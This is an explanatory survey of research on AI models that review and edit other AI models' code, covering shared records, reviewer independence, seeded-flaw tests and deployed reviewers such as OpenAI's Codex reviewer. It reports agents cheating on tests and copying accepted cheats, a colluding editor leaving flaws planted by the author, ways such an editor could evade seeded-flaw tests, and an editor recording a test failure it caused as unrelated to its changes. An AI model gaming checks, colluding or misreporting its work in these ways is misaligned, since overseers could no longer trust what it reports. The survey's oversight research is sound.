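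When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The teammates' cheats arose naturally, so some of the difference may come from problems that were easier to cheat on. But the effect remained in a later experiment that controlled the record. Adding one accepted cheat raised the share of cheating agents from 44% to 96% for the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

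Part of the reason is that the record showed agents how to cheat. Most of them copied a cheat even when the record labelled it "rejected". But the label also mattered. In one comparison, adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Even without an example to copy, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among team agents who had an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated.

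Each of these agents was trying to get its own code accepted and none was protecting a teammate, so they weren't colluding. Still, the experiments show how models can come to share a practice that breaks the overseer's rules without agreeing on it. An editor that reads a project's earlier code might similarly learn to treat a forbidden shortcut as normal, and then leave it in a draft or add it.

In another, more encouraging experiment by Vaid, a copy of GPT-5.6 Luna reviewing the work approved only 1 of 172 cheats, although the same model often cheated as a worker. Being the same model was not enough to make the reviewer side with the workers. But 172 workers then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of them cheated anyway. An overseer should therefore keep rejected work out of what later models read, though Vaid did not test whether this stops cheating from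 spreading.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for every Claude model or every task, since Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### An editor from another developer

An editor from a different developer is a natural precaution against every cause of a missed flaw, because it didn't write the draft, may have different blind spots, and is less likely to share an aim with the author. But the evidence on whether its blind spots differ is mixed.

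In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and check solutions. They measured the benefit of a checker as the accuracy of the answers it accepted minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of the accepted ones are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Checkers from another model family gave the largest gains, and models checking their own answers gave the smallest. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were similar to their own.

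Gorbett and colleagues found much less benefit. Choosing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 in one analysis, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another analysis, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

The two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues' checkers judged solutions that another model had written, as an editor does, so reasoning that resembled a checker's own could mislead it. Gorbett and colleagues gave both models fixed claims that neither had written, and read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Their models were also wrong fairly often, and the formula suggests that this reduces the value of diversity, because two models that make many errors will often be wrong together by chance.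 For the more accurate pair in the earlier example, with error rates of 10% and 5%, the same fall in correlation would reduce shared misses from 2.9% to 2.2%, or by about a quarter.

Using models from different developers is therefore a weak guarantee that the editor is independent of the author. Two companies may train on much of the same text, or one may train its model on the other's outputs. Lu and colleagues' "families" also don't always match developers, since they count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 separately. The overseer would do better to measure how often a particular author and editor miss the same flaws in the kind of work they will do. The assumption about aims is harder to test. Models from different developers could still share an aim, such as getting work accepted, if both developers reward it.

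### A fresh context

Starting a new conversation is easy and largely avoids the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. This matters most when the same model both writes and reviews, as in OpenAI's code review. But a new conversation helps only if the model knows enough to recognise the flaw.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed these texts in the original conversation or in a new one. The scores below combine precision and recall, like the F1 scores in the earlier tests of critics.

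| Review | F1 | Share of planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation, with only the finished work | 28.6% | 27.1% |
| New conversation, with the original request as well | 23.8% | 21.8% |
| Original conversation, one review | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Original conversation, second review | 21.7% | 22.7% |

Reviewing in a new conversation was clearly better than a second review in the original one, but not significantly better than a single review there. Song first reported an advantage over the single review too, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding records that could not be verified. Even in a new conversation, the model missed almost three-quarters of the errors. The errors were planted, so the model was not defending its own mistakes, and the test may understate the benefit of a new conversation for natural errors.

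An editor needs to see the task, but not the author's reasoning, the author's claims that the work is finished, or a list of what passed before. Vaid's results support leaving these out. After agents had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. That is close to the 32% of agents who cheated in the comparison group whose first problem had come with an empty record.

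A fresh context is less effective against collusion because it removes only some of the clues to who wrote the draft. The model may still recognise its own style or a signal placed in the code.

### Small edits with reasons

An editor that must keep its changes small has fewer places to hide a flaw, and if it also states its reasons, the overseer can test them. For the discount function, the reason might be "orders of exactly 100 now get the discount", and the shop can run that case. The shop can also see that this reason doesn't explain the change to the rounding, and reject that line.

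This assumes that someone reads the reasons and can tell when one is false or incomplete. A dishonest editor could give a true reason for a change that also does something else. A reason can also be honest but wrong, as Bai and colleagues found with their model's critiques. And limiting the size of a change doesn't stop sabotage that needs only one character, like replacing `>=` with `>`.

Reasons for changes also don't reveal a flaw that the editor chose to leave. An overseer could also ask the editor why it left the important lines alone, such as the line that handles an order of exactly 100. To hide a flaw there, the editor would have to make a false statement that the shop could check, instead of saying nothing.

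### A separate check of every change

A separate check can stop an editor from adding flaws, if the checker doesn't share the editor's blind spots or aims. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of bad changes. If their errors are independent, only 1% of bad changes get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, about 4.5% do.

That is the average correlation Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found among nine models from seven families. The models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the nine:

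*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2,

where *n* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. However many similar models joined the panel, the result could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of these questions divide people too, so the figures may not apply to code, where a test can settle many disputes.

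Adding a different kind of check is usually better than adding another model. Running the old and new versions of the discount function on thousands of order totals would expose the rounding change, even if no model noticed it. A person who knows the shop's rules may also catch things that models tend to miss. Somebody also has to check the unchanged lines for flaws the editor left alone, at least where sabotage would do the most harm.

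### Seeded flaws

Seeding means adding drafts that contain planted flaws to the editor's normal work, without telling it which drafts they are. The overseer knows where the flaws are and can count how many the editor misses. Any that remain must be removed before anyone uses the work.

Suppose the editor repairs all 300 seeded flaws. If its true miss rate is *m*, and each flaw is an independent test, the probability of no misses is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result, set the probability to 5%:

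(1 − *m*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. Chen used the same kind of exact bound for the problems that every model failed. As a rule of thumb, the limit after no misses in *n* tests is about 3/*n*, so showing that the miss rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 seeded flaws. One miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three misses raise it to about 2.6%.

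The result applies only to flaws like those the overseer seeded, and a saboteur would look for other kinds. Testing the editor on three hundred versions of the same boundary mistake shows little about whether it would catch missing safeguards or disguised backdoors. If a tenth of real sabotage is of an unseeded kind and the editor misses all of it, the overall miss rate could be about 11%, even if the editor caught every seeded flaw.

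The calculation also assumes that the editor can't tell seeded flaws from real ones. An editor that could always tell them apart would repair all 300 and leave the real sabotage in place. But the test can still work if the editor sometimes confuses them. If a colluding editor leaves every flaw it believes the author planted, and mistakes even 5% of the seeded flaws for the author's, it will leave about 15 of the 300, and its chance of repairing them all is less than one in a million. To pass, it would have to leave only the flaws it was very sure were the author's, and so would repair some of the real sabotage too. A secret signal between author and editor would defeat the test, because the seeded flaws would not carry it.

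How the overseer seeds flaws also affects whether a test detects leniency. Khullar and colleagues' models judged other models' patches well but their own less well, so a test using contractor-written flaws could make a lenient editor look reliable. When the same model is both author and editor, the overseer should also test it on natural mistakes from its own drafts, presented exactly as they would be in use.

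Tests with seeded flaws measure only which flaws the editor fails to remove. The overseer still needs the tests on sound drafts described earlier to find out whether the editor adds flaws.

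## What automated code review shows in daily use

In most of the tests described so far, the researchers knew which answers were flawed. A company that reviews new code every day doesn't know which changes are flawed, so it mostly has to judge its reviewer by how developers respond. OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, December 2025) describes one such reviewer, which the company trained as part of its Codex models. These models also write code.

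The reviewer examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that other people can inspect before merging them into the project. Because the reviewer is a critic model, the person who submitted the pull request decides whether to change anything, often with Codex's help. It reviews every pull request within OpenAI, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 a day from outside the company.

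### What the reviewer can see

Most earlier automated reviewers received only the changed lines, sometimes with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but it hides how a change affects the rest of the program. Suppose someone changes a shop's discount function to return prices in cents instead of dollars. The changed lines may contain no mistake, but the invoice code, which nobody touched, still expects dollars, so a customer who owes $90 gets a bill for $9,000.

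OpenAI's reviewer can read all of a project's files and run code, so it could find the invoice code and try an order. People judged its comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 was given only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the other files and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved the results further. CriticGPT influenced the reviewer's design, but it was built for simpler tasks and wasn't practical for daily use.

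These human judgements are uncertain too. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers struggled to assess comments on code they didn't maintain. More than once, she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and learned it was right only after an hour of investigation.

### When a comment is worth making

Developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time, and then it catches nothing. OpenAI therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest value, which they define as

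value = *P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(checking) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm),

where *P* is a probability and *C* is a cost. Suppose a comment is 80% likely to be correct. A correct comment saves 60 minutes of later work, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The expected value is

0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 41 minutes.

If the comment is only 10% likely to be correct, the value is

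0.1 × 60 − 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −8 minutes,

so the reviewer should stay silent. With these costs, a comment is worth making if it is more than about 21% likely to be correct. A comment can also be correct and have negative value, such as one about a spelling mistake in someone's private research notes.

The result depends heavily on how long it takes to check a comment. If checking takes an hour, as it sometimes did for Trębacz, even a comment that is certain to be correct saves only as much time as it takes to check.

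The harm a flaw could do matters as much as the chance that a comment about it is correct. If a flaw would cause 100 hours of work, a comment about it is worth making even when it is only 0.25% likely to be correct. But only about one in 400 such comments would identify a real flaw, and few developers would read that many. A setting that suits ordinary bugs may therefore hide weak signs of sabotage. Trębacz and colleagues let teams use written instructions to adjust the balance between missed flaws and false alarms, for a whole project or part of it. A team could ask for every suspicion about its payment code and only serious, near-certain problems elsewhere.

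The formula covers only the comments that the reviewer considers making. A flaw that it never notices doesn't enter the calculation.

### Separate checkers for training and for people

OpenAI also uses automated checks to score code while training Codex to write it. These checks can be oversensitive, because a false alarm in training doesn't interrupt anybody and catching as many mistakes as possible matters more. They can also use extra information about the task, such as exactly what the code should do, whereas a reviewer in daily use often has to infer the developer's intention from an incomplete description.

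Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one checker for both training and code review could make it fail at both. A model trained to satisfy an oversensitive checker might write overcautious or oddly styled code, which would frustrate users. Separate checkers may also help because training can teach a model to write flaws that its training checker misses, and a reviewer with the same weaknesses would miss them too.

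However, the separation is only partial. Codex is trained to review code for people as a separate task, but the same underlying model writes and reviews the code.

### What developers' responses can show

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Within OpenAI, authors changed the code after 52.7% of comments overall. More than 80% of the reactions that developers left on comments were positive.

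A code change doesn't confirm that the comment identified a real bug. The author may have made a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer, or trusted a mistaken comment. Authors may also ignore correct comments, especially if checking them takes an hour. The lower figure for Codex's code could mean that the reviewer raised more false alarms there, or that people took less care over code they hadn't written.

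Different measures of acceptance can give very different impressions. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a reviewer that uses several agents to look for bugs and check one another's findings, which takes about 20 minutes on average. It reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. But a developer who ignores a comment may not bother to mark it as wrong, so this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's.

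In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, independent researchers Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. Developers marked as resolved 54.8% of the comments by Codex, 67.2% of those by Cursor and 72.9% of those by GitHub's Copilot. "Resolved" means only that someone closed the discussion, so it doesn't show that the developer accepted the comment. Developers also accepted some comments that were left unresolved. In a sample of 470 unresolved discussions in which people had replied, they accepted the comment in 114, said that the code was intentional in 112, and said that the suggestion was incorrect in 67.

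*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an example of how a review comment can seem resolved when the flaw remains. A function should reject every quantity that isn't positive, but a reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The programmer adds a check for negative numbers, so the function now rejects −3, but it still accepts zero. A later version moves the check to a helper function and corrects it. Then someone changes the helper, and the function accepts zero again, although nobody has touched the lines the reviewer commented on.

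Alenezi tested several ways to track such problems, using artificial histories of small Python programs. One simple rule treated a problem as resolved once the lines under the review comment had changed. It labelled the problem resolved in 72.9% of the program versions that still contained it. The error rate may differ in real projects, but the test shows why an overseer should rerun the relevant check after later changes.

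### Flaws that the reviewer misses

The reviewer made no comment on 64% of the pull requests that Codex wrote. Some of these must have been sound, but the published figures don't show how many contained flaws.

Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on known flaws that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's code and people had confirmed. They varied how much computation the newer reviewer could use. Even with a small fraction of the computation Codex had used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. More computation mainly reduced false alarms. This supports the idea that checking code can take less computation than writing it.

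But the test can't include flaws that both the earlier reviewer and the people missed. If the newer reviewer misses the same kinds of flaws as the earlier one, its measured recall will be too high. The test also can't credit the newer reviewer for new findings, because nobody has checked whether they are correct.

Recall was consistently lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and it fell faster as the reviewer was given less computation. Codex may have already avoided the mistakes that are easy for it to see, leaving ones that are harder for a reviewer based on the same model to catch. An overseer who shortens reviews to save money may therefore lose the most protection on model-written code.

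Daniel Vaughan's *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that in a later evaluation by OpenAI, the reviewer missed 42% of the violations of project-specific rules that experienced reviewers would catch. When the project's instruction file stated the rules, it caught 98%. The shop's practice of rounding to the nearest cent is one such rule. Writing it down could help a reviewer catch the unwanted rounding change, but a team can write down only the rules it has thought of.

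### Whether the reviewer is keeping up with the author

Trębacz and colleagues recognise that a model that both writes and reviews code could learn to avoid its own checks. The writer may share the reviewer's blind spots, and reviewing code in the conversation that produced it would add the risk of self-attribution bias. The researchers cannot directly measure whether the model is avoiding the checks, so they compare how often the reviewer finds problems worth acting on in code by Codex and in code by people. They conclude that the reviewer "remains similarly effective" and that oversight has not become meaningfully weaker.

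This comparison could reveal a sudden failure but miss a gradual one. Suppose 100 pull requests by Codex contain 30 flaws, and the reviewer finds 24. A later version of Codex writes 60 flaws, many of them harder to see, and the reviewer again finds 24. The number of useful comments hasn't changed, but 36 flaws now get through instead of 6. A drop in useful comments would also be ambiguous, because Codex might be hiding its flaws better or writing fewer of them.

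The result is therefore weak evidence against sabotage. It is stronger evidence that a reviewer can be useful even when the same model wrote the code, since people still act on nearly half of its comments on Codex's code.

### Over-reliance

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. In the talk, Trębacz said that people had already begun to do this, though the problem was not yet prominent.

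Relying too much on an automated reviewer can cancel its benefit. Suppose people alone catch 50% of flaws and the automated reviewer catches 60%. If the two miss flaws independently, 20% get past both. If people stop looking because they trust the reviewer, 40% get through, which is only slightly better than the 50% that got through before. If the reviewer catches only 40%, the same change in behaviour lets 60% through, which is worse than having no automated reviewer.

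The pressure to rely on automated review is growing. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its weekly pull requests had more than doubled since the fourth quarter, and that review could easily become the bottleneck. Daniel Vaughan's *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a study of a medium-sized software company that set out to double its output. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled, and automated review overtook human review. The share of changes that developers later reverted held steady.

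That is encouraging, as is OpenAI's observation that fewer merged pull requests now need bug fixes. But OpenAI gives no figures, and the drop may be partly due to Codex writing better code. Developers revert changes only when they notice a problem, so neither result rules out subtle flaws.

Measures of the same tool can conflict. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a system that helps developers review their own changes by estimating what each change is for and how far the code departs from that purpose. Nobody had traced a defect to a change reviewed this way, but developers reverted 0.33% of these changes, compared with a usual rate of 0.17%. Developers might have used the system for riskier changes, or the difference might be due to chance.

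### When the reviewer makes the fix

Some automated reviewers now also write the fixes, which makes them editor models as well as critics. Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, has a feature called Autofix that starts agents on separate virtual machines, where they test the software and propose changes (Kaplan, *Closing the code review loop with Bugbot Autofix*). CodeRabbit, another automated reviewer, can open a new pull request containing its fixes. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* (2026) examined 519 of these pull requests and found 81 that followed work crediting another AI agent. Those 81 come close to an editor model repairing an author model's draft.

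*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), the largest independent study, compared replacements that AI agents and people suggested for particular lines of code across 300 projects. A suggestion counted as adopted only if the new code was closer to the suggestion than to the original and was still there when the pull request merged.

| Source | Fixes | What counts as accepted | Share accepted |
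|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | Bugbot Autofix | Change merged into the original pull request | Over 35% |
| Amplifying | CodeRabbit, after another agent's work | Separate pull request merged | 70.4% (57 of 81) |
| Zhong and colleagues | Suggestions by AI agents | Similar code in the merged project | 16.6% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Suggestions by people | Similar code in the merged project | 56.5% |

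The figures aren't directly comparable, because the tools, projects and definitions differ. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, AI agents made more than three times as many suggestions as people did, but developers adopted similar numbers from each, about 14,600 from agents and 14,500 from people. The agents therefore contributed a lot, but left developers with many more suggestions to reject.

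Zhong and colleagues also examined 383 suggestions by AI agents that developers had discussed but not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were incorrect or would have broken the code. For another 24.0%, developers fixed the problem differently, so the agent may have found a real flaw but offered a repair they didn't want. When developers did adopt suggestions from agents, the code became slightly more complex on average, whereas suggestions from people made it slightly simpler.

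Acceptance is weaker evidence of quality when accepting a fix takes little effort. Kaplan reports that the share of Bugbot's findings that users resolved before merging rose from 52% to 76%, and takes this as a sign of fewer false alarms. A ready-made fix may also encourage people to accept a finding. Cynthia and colleagues found that including replacement code in a comment was the strongest predictor that developers would resolve it. According to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, users can apply several fixes at once. Cursor's *Bugbot Autofix* adds that teams can let the tool put its changes directly into their code without asking anyone, so a fix may be accepted without anyone reading it.

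There appear to be no published figures on how often developers revert automatic fixes after merging them or later find them to be wrong. Research on AI-written code suggests that a low revert rate would not be enough to show that the fixes are correct. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that developers reverted AI-written code about 0.9 times as often as code written by people, but tools that look for errors in running programs reported problems in it about 1.3 times as often. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes a study in which code written by AI agents lasted about as long as code written by people but needed corrections at a rate about 49% higher.

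### Fixes that break working code

In *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), the company Imbue directly tested whether review can break working code, though on benchmark tasks. One agent wrote code, another reviewed it, and a third acted on the comments. Fifteen of the drafts had passed all their tests before review. The reviewer commented on eight of them, mostly to ask for more tests, and one of the fifteen no longer passed after the fixes.

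This gives a breakage rate of about 7%, but with so few drafts the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 32%. For an editor with a 60% fix rate, the break-even point could be as low as 0.3% of drafts or as high as 35%. That range is too wide for a team to decide whether to apply fixes automatically.

In one case, Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colours, and the reviewer asked only for more tests. Claude Sonnet added them but also rewrote the rounding. An existing test then failed, and Sonnet recorded the failure as unrelated to its changes.

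Longer comments made such overreach more common. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when given the reviewer's full explanations, compared with 19 when given short summaries. Opus changed 11 lines with the full explanations and 9 with the summaries. In the worst example, Sonnet responded to a long explanation by redesigning part of a program across eight files, and all nine tests of the new feature failed. Given a summary of the same comments, it fixed the reported problems in four lines. The detail that helps a person check a comment can therefore lead a weaker editing model to attempt too much.

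The original instruction to the editor, Sonnet, was to fix the problems raised in the comments. When Imbue told Sonnet to make only the repairs it was confident about, it made smaller changes and the severe failures disappeared. Imbue recommends that people handle the problems the editor skips.
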